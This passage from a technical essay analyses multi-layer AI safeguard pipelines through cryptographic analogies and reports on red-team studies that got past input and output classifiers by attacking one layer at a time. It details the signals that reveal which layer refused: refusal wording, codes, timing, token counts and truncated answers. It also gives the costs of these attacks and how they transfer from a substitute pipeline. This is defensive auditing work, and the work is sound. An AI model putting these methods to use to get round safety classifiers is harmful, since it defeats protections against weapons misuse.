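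Pommerening traces the name of this method, the meet-in-the-middle attack, to Merkle and Hellman in 1981, and notes that the idea had already worked against rotor machines, the mechanical ciphers of the first half of the twentieth century. In *Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (2010), Moore credits Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman with inventing the attack. They studied the cost of searching for DES keys in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977).

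Some wrong pairs of keys produce matching halfway texts by chance. DES works on 64-bit blocks, so among the 2¹¹² possible pairs, about 2¹¹²/2⁶⁴ = 2⁴⁸ wrong ones will match on one known block. Testing the matching pairs on a second known block leaves an average of 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴ = 1/65,536 wrong pairs.

The larger obstacle is memory, which is why Moore calls the attack a trade-off between space and time. One table has 2⁵⁶ entries, which take up about a million terabytes if each holds an eight-byte text and a seven-byte key. An attacker with room for only 2⁴⁰ entries can process the first keys in 2¹⁶ batches, but has to run through all the second keys again for each batch, so the work rises to about 2⁷² operations. With room for a single entry, it rises to 2¹¹². The work needed for a search that splits by structure can therefore range from the sum to the product, depending on how much the attacker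 can store.

The usual fix was to encrypt a third time, with a third independent key. Wherever the attacker splits the three encryptions, one side contains two keys, so the search takes about 2¹¹² operations, the strength designers had expected from two encryptions.

The last case concerns hash functions used as fingerprints for files. An attacker wants a *collision*, two different files with the same fingerprint, perhaps to get someone to sign one and then substitute the other. With a 128-bit fingerprint, this takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, because every new file can match any of the earlier ones. Some designers joined the fingerprints from two different hash functions end to end. A pair of files then has to collide under both functions, and with 256 bits in total this should take 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ attempts.

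In 2004 the cryptographer Antoine Joux showed that an attacker can find two files that share both of two 128-bit fingerprints in about 2⁷⁰ attempts. This works if one of the fingerprint functions is of the usual kind, which reads a file block by block and carries forward only a 128-bit running value. The attacker first finds two blocks that lead to the same running value, which takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. Starting from that value, the attacker finds another such pair, and continues until there are 64 pairs. Any choice of one block from each pair makes a file, and all these files have the same first fingerprint. Finding the pairs takes about 64 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁰ attempts in total, while the number of possible files doubles with each pair, reaching 2⁶⁴. Among that many files, the attacker can expect two to share the second fingerprint as well.

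All 2⁶⁴ files already have the same hash under the first function, so searching among them for a match under the second cannot disturb the first match. In the terms used for AI pipelines, retention is exactly one. The result holds even if the second hash function is flawless and has nothing in common with the first. Joining the two is no weaker than using the stronger function alone, just as searching layers separately never takes less work than searching the strongest layer. But a designer who wants the full 2¹²⁸ needs a single function with a longer running value throughout, so that the attacker cannot collect easy collisions in one part of it.

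### What hiding the response repairs

When the system's responses are what split the search, the attacker has to keep testing guesses on the real system, so the defender can change the responses or count the attempts. The attacker doesn't need access to the real system during the search if the split comes from the structure of the safeguard itself.

| Case | What the attacker needs from the defender | Effect of hiding which part failed | Effect of limiting attempts |
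|---|---|---|---|
| TENEX password | a response to every guess | restores the joint search | slows the search |
| Wi-Fi Protected Setup PIN | a response to every guess | little, because a later message gives the same information | slows the search |
| Master-keyed lock | one working key and a yes or no for each trial | none, because the lock does not show which part failed | none without a way to count trials |
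| LAN Manager hash | one copy of the stored hash | none | none |
| Double encryption | two known blocks in original and encrypted form | none | none |
| Joined hash functions | nothing, because the functions are public | none | none |

Hiding the response is a full repair only for TENEX, where the revealing notice was not needed to check a password. (Error messages and response times have similarly split searches for secrets protected by TLS and RSA.) It is only a partial repair for the Wi-Fi standard, whose designers built the split into the messages themselves; the routers' error messages only made it easier to use. *Offline bruteforce attack on WPS* (2014), a conference presentation, points out that proving the PIN in two halves was meant to let each side detect an impostor, and that the scheme looks sound if nobody gets more than one try at a PIN. It also describes how an impostor in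 contact with a device that knows the PIN can receive enough to test guesses at each half on its own computer.

An AI pipeline that returns the same refusal whichever layer fires resembles Blaze's lock more than a repaired TENEX. It gives a yes or no for the whole request, but outsiders can still search one layer at a time if they can make requests that are sure to pass all the others. An assessor who has confirmed that all refusals look identical still has to check whether outsiders can do this.

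Structural splits correspond to separable access, in which an attacker can test one layer apart from the others. If the attacker has a copy of a layer, uniform refusals do not hinder tests on that copy, and a query budget does not count them. The successful repairs to structural splits all changed how the parts fit together. The NT hash, for example, processed the whole password together instead of in separate parts. A pipeline's designer could also keep the attacker from getting a copy of the layer, an option that the designers of a public hash function do not have.

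### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

Once a character of a TENEX password is guessed correctly, it stays correct, but a text that passes a classifier once may fail the next time. This is especially likely if the classifier checks the main model's answer, since its wording varies between attempts. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the attacker can reliably get past that layer.

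Suppose that 1 candidate text in 100 passes a layer every time and the other 99 each pass 5 per cent of the time by luck. After a single pass, the chance that a candidate is the reliable one is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent. After three passes in a row, it is about 99 per cent. The extra checking adds few attempts because the attacker repeats only the candidates that passed. Finding and confirming a reliable text takes about 107 attempts on average instead of 100. Similarly, in double encryption, a second test removes nearly all the accidental matches without bringing back the joint search. Unreliable verdicts protect a pipeline much better if even the best candidates often fail. If those candidates pass only half the time, an attacker who still requires three passes in a row needs about eight times as many candidates.

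Interference between the parts matters more. The pins in Blaze's ordinary lock do not affect one another, and neither do the halves of a LAN Manager password. The parts of an attack on an AI pipeline can affect one another, which lowers retention. In a master-ring lock, the interference is deliberate and complete. A pipeline falls somewhere between the ordinary lock and the master-ring lock, and its designer cannot tell where from a diagram of its layers.

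Classifiers differ from PINs in two other ways that favour the attacker. A PIN has one correct value, while a classifier may let through many texts, so if one solution makes another layer harder to pass, the attacker can look for a different one. A wrong PIN doesn't reveal how close it was, but texts similar to one that passed a classifier may be more likely to pass as well, which lets an attacker improve a partial success instead of starting again.

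An attacker who works on a substitute pipeline has a less exact copy than the thief with a LAN Manager hash. A text that defeats the substitute may fail on the real pipeline, whereas a password that matches the stolen hash will also work on the original system. Suppose one such text in 20 carries over and the substitute has three layers, each with a bypass probability of 1/100. With perfect retention, finding each text takes an average of 300 attempts on the substitute. The attacker therefore needs, on average, about 6,000 attempts on the substitute and 20 on the real pipeline. If the provider blocks accounts after ten refusals, about 40 per cent of such attackers will succeed before losing access.

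## What tests of AI safeguard pipelines have found

Tests of AI pipelines seldom report the bypass probabilities and retention used in the cost formulas, and many combinations of strong and weak layers can produce the same overall success rate. Several tests still provide evidence on whether an attacker's costs add or multiply.

### A staged attack on an open pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues built their pipelines around Qwen3-14B, an openly published language model, with a classifier before and after it. They compared six classifiers, all smaller than the main model. Other developers had made four of them specifically to detect harmful text. The remaining two were ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, instructed to judge whether a text was dangerous.

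McKenzie and colleagues mainly used ClearHarm, a set of questions about weapons written so that any real answer would contain information that could cause severe harm. They first tried three conventional attacks designed for a model on its own. The attacks made 40, 200 and 1,000 tries at each question, respectively, and a question counted as a success for the attacker if any try worked. Against the bare model, the attacks succeeded on 99, 100 and 62 per cent of the questions. When Gemma 2 checked the requests and the answers, all three succeeded on 0 per cent.

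The number of layers was a poor guide to how well a pipeline resisted attack. All six pipelines had three layers, but the best conventional attack's success rate ranged from 0 per cent (with Gemma 2) to 100 per cent (with WildGuard, one of the specialised classifiers).

McKenzie and colleagues then attacked the Gemma 2 pipeline in stages, with semi-separable access that let them see which layer had blocked each request. They built each of four attacks from parts that had already worked against the layers they targeted. The best attack got harmful answers to 71 per cent of the ClearHarm questions within 40 tries per question, and the other three did less well.

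Developing the attack took 507 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost about $1,000. The input classifier accounted for 71 of those hours and the output classifier for 436. The total excludes earlier experiments with different settings, which McKenzie and colleagues say were also costly.

The researchers also tested whether the attack would transfer between pipelines. They developed the parts aimed at the two classifiers on a substitute pipeline, where the classifiers had simpler instructions and their scores were visible. This attack succeeded on 33 per cent of the questions. It took only 15 processor-hours, or about $30, and at most 40 tries per question on the real pipeline.

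### How far the result supports the sum

The 507 hours are a sum because McKenzie and colleagues searched for a way past one classifier and then for a way past the other. A round of searching against the output classifier took about five times as much computing as a round against the input classifier, because the main model had to write an answer each time. If an attempt at layer i takes cᵢ units of computing, the expected total for separate searches is c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + … + cₖ/pₖ. An early layer that needs little computing per attempt may add little to this total, even if it takes many attempts to get past.

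The parts of the attack that got past the classifiers worked on many different questions. An attacker would spend the 507 hours once, and each further question would take at most another 40 tries. If the same parts still work, an estimate based on the first harmful answer will greatly overstate the effort needed for the hundredth.

The test does not show how many more requests a joint search would have needed. The conventional attacks were the closest to a joint search, because they repeatedly made fresh attempts on the whole pipeline without using any information about which layer had blocked them. But they were too short to show how long a joint search would take. Even 1,000 failures on a question show only that the average search would probably take more than about 333 tries, and the actual number could be 1,000 or a billion. The staged attack was also allowed far more requests, several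 million by a rough count from the published settings, so a joint search of the same length might have succeeded too.

A fair comparison would run the same search program on the same pipeline twice, once showing which layer blocked each attempt and once hiding it, and count the attempts each search needed. Without that comparison, the 0 and 71 per cent results show only that a separate search can defeat a pipeline that withstood conventional attacks, at a price a small group could afford. The claim that a joint search would have needed the product of the attempts for each layer is an inference from the formulas. The product would probably be an overestimate for this pipeline anyway, because Gemma 2 served as both classifiers, and two layers built on one model are likely to share weaknesses.

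The gap between 71 and 33 per cent does not measure only the value of seeing which layer blocked a request, because the two attacks also differed in the feedback available during development, the questions used to develop them, the length of the searches and the number of times McKenzie and colleagues ran them. A longer transfer attack might have scored higher.

The transfer attack also relied on access that a real attacker might lack. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best parts by checking them against the individual classifiers of the real pipeline. They had run the search ten times for each classifier and took one candidate from each run, so they had 10 + 10 = 20 candidates to check. An attacker who could test only the whole pipeline would have had up to 10 × 10 = 100 pairs to choose from. That number is still manageable, although at 40 tries per pair it would mean up to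 4,000 requests, many of them blocked. The 33 per cent result is therefore evidence that parts found using a substitute can work on the real pipeline, but only weak evidence of what such an attacker would achieve with the same effort.

The drop from 99 per cent success on the bare model to 71 per cent for the combined attack gives a rough estimate of retention. If every try at every question has the same chance of success, 99 per cent success within 40 tries means about 11 per cent per try, and 71 per cent means about 3 per cent. The attack on the model therefore kept at least 0.28 of its original success rate per try when the parts for the classifiers were added. The true retention may be higher, because the classifiers probably caused some of the failures. At 0.28, the average number of tries per question rises from about 9 to about 33. This interference fell far short of making the search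 joint again.

McKenzie and colleagues repeated the staged attack with three other main models and a broader set of harmful questions, and its lowest success rate was above 30 per cent. They caution that commercial pipelines probably use much larger models and that they tested only in English. They also doubt that their transfer attack would work against an output classifier that checks the answer while the model is still generating it, as some companies' classifiers may do to save time.

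### Three quantities that are easily confused

Alotaibi and Ahmed asked whether tests of single layers can predict how the whole stack will perform. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Two were simple filters for unusual text, two were probes of the model's internal activity, and one was a classifier, which they call the guard model, that checked both requests and answers. The other two were an added instruction to refuse harmful requests and a procedure that answered several altered copies of a request and went with the majority. They then ran an automated attack on each layer, using 100 harmful requests and repeating every search three times. They assumed the attacker knew how each layer worked.

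Tests of safeguard pipelines can measure whether the same harmful requests get past two layers when the attacker writes a new prompt for each layer, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, or how often an attacker defeats the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that none of these measurements can substitute for another. Calculating the chance that two layers both fail requires data on failures on the same prompt, while measuring the risk its owner faces requires attacking the whole stack.

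When the attacker wrote separate prompts, the correlation between any two layers' failures, leaving out the guard model, was between 0.49 and 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model twice with no layers, the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and by one of their estimates this explained 71 per cent of the apparent overlap between layers. An assessor who put these correlations into the formula would count easy requests as a shared weakness of the layers.

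Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their searches and sent each one through every layer. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so both passed on the model's own answers. Their results therefore had a correlation of 1, which was also misleading because it might suggest that the two layers had missed the same attacks. The other filter blocked 7 prompts, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend sending the same prompts to the unprotected model as well, to identify layers that have no effect.

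A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed the outcome, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. Multiplying the layers' bypass probabilities would therefore overstate the protection this probe adds.

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the full stack. They compared the result with an estimate from the separate tests of each layer, in which a request counted as dangerous only if it had got past every layer when that layer was tested alone. Because the guard model did nearly all the blocking, they also tested the stack without it.

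| Stack | Harmful answers when attacked as a whole | Estimate from separate tests | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, Vicuna | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| Six layers, Llama 2 | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Seven layers, Vicuna | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Seven layers, Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Both six-layer stacks failed more often than estimated, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The seven-layer stacks failed too rarely for a useful comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of layers on Vicuna. In all four, the estimate was too low, and the pair did no better than its stronger layer alone.

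They attribute the gaps to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search probably accounts for part of them. In either case, the estimate makes a stack look safer than it is. If two attacks on the bare model each succeeded on 74 per cent of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on about 67 per cent. Their estimation method would therefore show two layers that do nothing as stopping 7 per cent of requests. The gap was also about 7 percentage points for the pair of text filters, which blocked almost none of these prompts.

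The test does not settle whether a product of success rates would have been a better estimate. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six layers on Vicuna gives about 14 per cent, far below the measured 57 per cent, but this counts the model's own refusals six times because each layer was tested together with the model. Starting from the bare model's 74 per cent and multiplying by the share of successes that remained with each layer gives about 64 per cent, which is slightly too high. All these figures describe whole searches by an attacker who knew the layers, so they do not show whether the number of attempts an attacker needs adds or multiplies across layers.

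The stack also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests implied. The bare Vicuna model refused 8 per cent of a set of harmless prompts. When the layers were tested separately, 60 per cent of the prompts were refused by at least one layer, but the full stack of seven refused 83 per cent. On another set, the stack refused 398 of 400. Adding layers to make attacks harder may therefore push refusals of harmless requests past a tolerable level before attacks become as hard as the designer wants.

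The two models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and every attack was a single message. The finding that testing layers separately overstates the strength of the whole stack needs to be replicated on the kinds of pipeline that companies now use.

### Partial and complete bypasses of commercial systems

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues attacked two commercial systems by working on each layer separately, though not with exactly the same method as on the open pipeline. They got harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when a language model could reword the questions. They also got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. Both companies agreed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

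These results support the additive model of attacker cost insofar as they show that searching for a way past each layer separately can succeed on pipelines in public use. But in one part of the Opus 4 test, McKenzie and colleagues' automated search could not get past the input classifier from scratch, because the classifier blocked every attempt and left the program nothing to improve on. A strong enough layer can therefore make an attack impractical even when the costs of the layers only add. The researchers also say they would have lost their account over the blocked requests if Anthropic had not approved the test.

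FAR.AI, which led this research, briefly described its work on GPT-5 in the newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Its testers found the safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models but still got past all the real-time layers. OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. The newsletter does not include the number of attempts, so the result does not favour either formula.

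An attack that bypasses one layer may still fail against the whole pipeline. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on its tests of that model, describes experts who tried to get help with biological weapons. With sustained effort, they got the model to give answers it should have refused, but a separate classifier caught the most serious of these bypasses. OpenAI used the findings to check its safeguards before release, and reports that the final version blocked every serious bypass the experts had found and verified.

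This is evidence for the part of the product argument about a single attempt, since a prompt that beat one layer still failed against another. It is much weaker evidence about a search. An attacker searching against each layer separately would already have a bypass of the model alone after the first stage, and OpenAI does not report how much work it would take to add a part that gets past the classifier. Blocking bypasses that testers have already found is also easier than withstanding a new search.

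The same model's safeguards against cyberattacks did worse in a test by UK AISI. The safeguards included the model's own refusals and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower one judged whether to block the answer. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a single bypass that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI gave them, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final changes worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

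Six hours is hard to reconcile with attacker effort that multiplies across several strong layers. The experts may have solved the layers separately, one trick may have worked on all of them, or the layers may have been weak. OpenAI's account of the test omits how many attempts the experts made and what they could see of each layer, so nobody can tell these explanations apart.

More is public about the access testers had in an earlier round. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's tests of the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The testers could use versions of the model with some safeguards removed, read the monitoring models' reasoning, and turn off individual protections to study the rest. OpenAI also exempted the testers from account bans. This arrangement was close to separable access, and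 it led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round. By the end, according to the company, finding one attack that evaded the whole system on many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. Outsiders would have had less access and would probably have lost their accounts. The test therefore suggests that improving the individual layers can make a separate search take a lot of effort, even for attackers who can study each layer. It doesn't show how much effort a joint search would have taken, because the testers had no reason to run one.

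The same document gives an example of weaknesses that mattered only in combination. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that its testers at first thought were useless to an attacker because of the system's other protections. They later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time, so an attacker would need about two tries on average. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These protections were meant to stop someone from taking over a user's session rather than to block harmful questions, but the result shows that an assessor should not dismiss a partial bypass just because it achieves nothing by itself.

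For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into making the main model itself resist attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly harder to get past than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker can search for a way past each layer separately, this gain matters most when the main model was already the hardest layer to get past.

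## Checking whether an outsider can tell which layer refused

An attacker with access only to the whole pipeline can search for a way past each layer separately if blocked responses differ from layer to layer. The operator is best placed to check for these differences because its logs record which layer blocked each request, while an attacker has to infer it. The operator can collect the responses users received, label each with the correct layer, and measure how often someone who sees only the response could guess the layer.

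### Where layer signals come from

The most obvious sign of which layer refused is the wording of the refusal, including its language and whether it mentions the subject of the request. Software that uses the pipeline through its programming interface also receives codes with the text, such as an error number or a stated reason why the answer ended. Removing these codes would make it harder for honest developers who use them to handle refusals properly.

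An outsider can use response times to tell all three layers apart. The model's own refusal takes about as long as generating a sentence or two, so it tends to arrive later than a block by the input classifier but sooner than a block by an output classifier that reads only finished answers.

Some pipelines display the answer while the model is still writing it and let the output classifier stop it partway. An answer that stops midway shows that the request passed the input classifier and that the model had begun to comply. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it also reveals the start of a harmful answer, and that an attacker could piece together much of the rest from several such fragments.

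Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. If the usage record for a blocked request lists 900 output tokens but the user received 20, the pipeline has probably withheld an answer. A record with no output tokens suggests that the input classifier blocked the request. Even if the response omits the count, the user may be able to work it out later from a bill or prepaid balance.

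Account notices can also reveal which layer refused. If only the input classifier's blocks count towards a warning or suspension, the notice identifies that layer, although it may arrive days later and refer to a group of requests.

Some companies also offer a classifier as a separate service. If it is the same classifier the pipeline uses, or a closely related one, an outsider can submit a blocked request to it and treat the verdict as evidence about which layer refused. The operator should include these verdicts in the audit, along with everything else a user can see.

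Published information about what services disclose goes out of date quickly. Around the start of 2026, McKenzie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 as current examples. Both models date from 2025, and both companies have since released newer ones, so the findings are not evidence about later models. A company can also change its codes, charges or notices without changing the model. An operator who builds a product on another company's model should look up that company's current refusal codes and check whether the product passes them on to users.

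### Measuring how much a response discloses

The audit starts with a sample of blocked requests, each labelled with the layer that blocked it. For each request, the operator records everything a user could observe, including the text, codes, time until the first and last words appeared, token count, charge and any later notice. The operator should measure the timings from an ordinary account on an outside network, because internal logs leave out whatever happens between the server and the user.

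The operator then uses part of the sample to train a guesser, a program that predicts which layer refused from these observations, and tests it on the rest. All the responses to one request should go into the same part. Otherwise the guesser may do well just by recognising requests it was trained on.

Even a program that ignored the responses and always named the commonest layer would be right some of the time. Only accuracy above that level is evidence of a layer signal. Suppose that the test part contains 1,000 blocked responses, with these invented results:

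| Layer that blocked the request | Guess: main model | Guess: input classifier | Guess: output classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 660 | 30 | 10 | 700 |
| Input classifier | 150 | 48 | 2 | 200 |
| Output classifier | 35 | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 845 | 83 | 72 | 1,000 |

The guesser was right 660 + 48 + 60 = 768 times, or 76.8 per cent of the time. Always naming the main model would have been right 70 per cent of the time, so the guesser's advantage was 6.8 percentage points. This is unlikely to be chance, because the guesser gained 108 correct answers by sometimes naming a different layer and lost only 40. Without a signal, it would have lost more than it gained.

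The output classifier is easier to recognise than one would expect from the overall advantage. It made only 10 per cent of the blocks, but when the guesser names it, the guess is right 60 times out of 72 (83 per cent). These are the most useful blocks to recognise for an attacker who wants to know whether a request has got past the first two layers. The input classifier is much harder to tell from the main model, since the guesser identifies only 48 of its 200 blocks.

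The operator should therefore calculate the share of each layer's blocks that the guesser identifies correctly, then average the shares. Here the shares are 94.3, 24 and 60 per cent, which average 59.4 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing without any information. Unlike overall accuracy, this average does not rise or fall just because one layer fires more often than the others.

The requests can also indicate the layer. If the input classifier mostly stops requests about weapons and the model mostly refuses requests about fraud, attackers can make a fair guess from the request alone. To separate the two effects, the operator can train a second guesser on only the requests. If it scores 74 per cent, and a guesser trained on both requests and responses scores 79 per cent, the responses add 5 percentage points. For a cleaner test, the operator can change the thresholds in a private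 copy of the pipeline so that different layers block the same requests.

If a guesser does no better than always naming the most common layer, that result is weaker evidence than a success would be. A better guesser might have found a signal, or the operator might have left something out of the test that an outsider would notice. The test is also too easy for the pipeline to pass if the guesser sees only one response at a time, because an attacker can send the same request again.

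### Why a small advantage matters

Suppose that two layers block requests equally often, that their average response times differ by 50 milliseconds, and that each layer's response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. The best guess at which layer refused, based on a single response time, is right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. But averaging over m repeats reduces the standard deviation to 200/√m milliseconds and leaves the 50-millisecond difference unchanged.

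In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007) use a rule of thumb for when someone can tell two times apart with an error rate of about 5 per cent in each direction. The difference has to be at least 3.4 times the standard deviation of the noise that remains. If σ is the noise in a single measurement and d is the difference, the attacker needs

m = (3.4 × σ/d)² = (3.4 × 200/50)² = 13.6², or about 185 repeats.

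| Responses averaged | Remaining variation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 55% |
| 16 | 50 ms | 69% |
| 64 | 25 ms | 84% |
| 185 | 15 ms | 96% |
| 400 | 10 ms | 99% |

The row for 64 repeats uses the looser standard applied earlier to estimate how noise affects the effort of a whole search. Because the number of repeats grows with the square of σ/d, detecting a difference of 25 milliseconds would take 740 repeats. The calculation assumes that the same layer blocks every repeat, that noise is independent between responses, and that the attacker already knows the typical time for each layer. Each repeat is also a blocked request that the provider can count.

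A small audit can miss a signal that an attacker could use. With 1,000 test responses from two equally common layers, a guesser's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 51 per cent would look like chance. If the extra point came from a real difference in response times, an attacker could reach 96 per cent accuracy with about 4,600 repeats. The operator would need 10,000 test responses for a one-point advantage to be twice its standard error. For timing, it is therefore better to train a guesser on a sample and also compare the layers' response times across the full logs.

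Crosby and colleagues tested how small a timing difference repeated measurements can detect. Their server waited for a set time before replying, and computers on the local network and around the world measured the delay. With 1,000 measurements, they could distinguish differences as small as 30 microseconds over the internet, less than a thousandth of the 50 milliseconds in the example. Neither distance nor the number of network connections along the way clearly affected the noise. Heavy traffic on a web server added only about one microsecond.

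An operator therefore cannot rely on internet noise to hide a difference of tens of milliseconds. Most of the noise that protects an AI pipeline probably comes from the pipeline itself, because requests wait for processors and answers vary in length. The test server had neither source of variation, so the operator has to measure this noise directly.

An audit should compare the layers' fast replies as well as their average times, because two layers might have similar averages but different fastest times. Network delays are lopsided, since a reply can arrive much later than usual but not much earlier. Crosby and colleagues found that this made both the average and the median poor summaries. A time near the fast end of the range, such as one that only 5 per cent of replies beat, distinguished the delays much better.

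Kario (2023) improved on these measurements in *Out of the Box Testing*. He objects that the earlier study's main statistical test treats measurements as independent, although a server may run slower for a while and affect many in a row. He mixed the different kinds of request together and compared neighbouring measurements in pairs. A sample 100 times as large revealed differences a tenth of the size, in line with the square rule. He could detect a difference of about 10 nanoseconds across a metropolitan network, so a difference judged too small to measure may later become measurable.

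Kario also found that such tests can raise false alarms. With 200,000 observations, his test reported a difference between identical requests about eight times in ten, because the testing program behaved slightly differently for each group. The false alarms stopped when he prepared the requests in random order beforehand and sent them all with the same code. An operator can check for this by including two identical sets of requests that the same layer blocks. If the guesser can tell the two sets apart, the audit has a fault.

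### How the signal kept returning in TLS and RSA

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, has had a similar problem for more than two decades. In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt an RSA-protected message without the key by sending altered versions to a server and watching its responses. The attack worked if the server responded differently to valid and invalid messages.

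In 2002, Serge Vaudenay found a related weakness in the way TLS protected ordinary data. The sender attaches an authentication code to the message, adds padding to fill the last block, and then encrypts everything. The receiver decrypts it, checks the padding, and then checks the code. An altered message nearly always fails one of these checks, and Vaudenay showed that anyone who can tell which check failed can work out the original text.

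A block of 16 bytes has 256¹⁶ possible contents. Someone who can tell when the padding is correct can find each byte separately, like guessing a password one character at a time. Each byte takes at most about 256 attempts, so the whole block takes at most about 16 × 256 = 4,096.

According to ImperialViolet (2013), a blog by a developer of TLS software, TLS had different error codes for the two failures, but this did not lead to a practical attack because TLS encrypted the error messages too. The designers still revised the standard so that both failures produced the same error. In about 2010, a developer reported in *NSS should not send the decryption_failed alert* that Mozilla's TLS library was still sending the separate code, which the latest version of the standard prohibited.

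Using the same error code for padding and authentication failures did not remove the difference in response time. In 2003, Brice Canvel and colleagues showed that OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, replied sooner when the padding was wrong because it skipped the authentication check. A pipeline similarly replies sooner if it skips its later layers after the input classifier blocks a request.

The next repair was to run the authentication check even after the padding had failed. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) explains that the receiver then has no valid padding length, so it cannot locate the end of the message. The standard recommended treating the message as if it had no padding. It acknowledged that this could make the check take slightly longer, but described the difference as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". ImperialViolet quotes a similar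 warning from the source code of another TLS library.

In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson showed that attackers could exploit the timing difference. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to their attack, a variant of it or an older attack. Against OpenSSL, the basic attack needed about 8.4 million connections to recover one block reliably, and the attacker had to be on the same local network. Under more favourable conditions, with malicious code running in the victim's browser, they estimated that 8,192 connections would be enough to recover each byte of a login cookie. Another group had already found essentially the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

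The older RSA problem also persisted. In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2017) reported vulnerable products from at least eight vendors and open-source projects, almost two decades after the original attack, even though the standards had included countermeasures for years. To demonstrate the attack, they signed a message with the private key for Facebook's website. Their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, lists vulnerable subdomains on 27 of the 100 most popular domains.

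Some vulnerable servers sent different error codes, but others sent the same error twice, reset the connection or stopped replying until it timed out, according to the conference slides for *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018). An audit of an AI pipeline should likewise record duplicate messages, dropped connections and requests that never receive a reply, which a data set of only completed refusals would miss. The operator should repeat the audit after changing any component, because a supplier's update can bring back a signal that an earlier repair removed.

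A signal that shows which layer refused is less damaging in an AI pipeline than the same kind of signal in TLS, where a long enough series of failures reveals the secret text. In an AI pipeline, the signal only helps the attacker direct the search for something that gets past each layer. But the timing differences can be much larger in an AI pipeline, where the time needed to write an answer can make delays differ by seconds. TLS developers were trying to remove differences of microseconds or less.

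### Why a security proof did not prevent the attacks

Cryptographers had proved that the way TLS combined encryption and authentication was secure, provided that an attacker could not tell why decryption had failed. The proofs were correct, but developers had not managed to build a system that met this condition.

Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues, in *On Symmetric Encryption with Distinguishable Decryption Failures* (2013), examined what happens when an attacker can tell decryption failures apart. The usual definition of security lets the attacker submit almost any altered message for decryption, but every failure produces the same symbol. They replaced this symbol with a list, so that a system could fail in several recognisable ways. The entries need not be written messages, since identical errors that arrive at different times can count as different entries.

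This change invalidates a standard result. Cryptographers had shown that a system is secure against an attacker who submits altered messages if it has two properties: it hides the contents from someone who can obtain encryptions of chosen messages, and it prevents anyone without the key from making a new encrypted message that the receiver accepts. All the attacker's altered messages then fail, and if they all fail in the same way, the attacker learns nothing from them. If there are several kinds of failure, the attacker can learn from which kind occurs, even if no altered message is accepted. Boldyreva and colleagues constructed systems that have both properties but are still insecure.

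An assessment of an AI pipeline can have the same gap. Testers who record only whether each request succeeded may find no successes, even though the blocked responses contain enough information for an attacker to work on one layer at a time. The test results should also include what the outsider saw on each failure.

Boldyreva and colleagues consider it dangerous to assume that all failures look alike, because it has often been false in real systems. They also proved that the sender can avoid the problem by encrypting first and then calculating the authentication code from the encrypted message. The receiver can then check the code before decrypting anything, so an altered message fails at that check and the attacker never sees how the later steps would have failed.

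## Giving the same refusal whichever layer fires

An AI pipeline cannot reject every bad request at its first check, because the output classifier has nothing to judge until the main model writes an answer. An operator who finds that failures reveal which layer fired therefore has to make failures at different layers look the same.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving the same refusal whichever layer fires, but did not test it. They expect it to stop the staged version of their attack, which depends on knowing which layer is currently blocking. The changes it requires hide different signals and have very different drawbacks.

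### One wording, one format, one charge

The operator can return the same sentence and the same code for every refusal. This takes almost no computing when a classifier fires. The main model's own refusals are harder, because they are ordinary text with nothing to mark them as refusals for the surrounding software. The operator has to detect them, perhaps with another classifier, and replace them. If the operator misses one, an attacker can tell from its wording that the main model refused.

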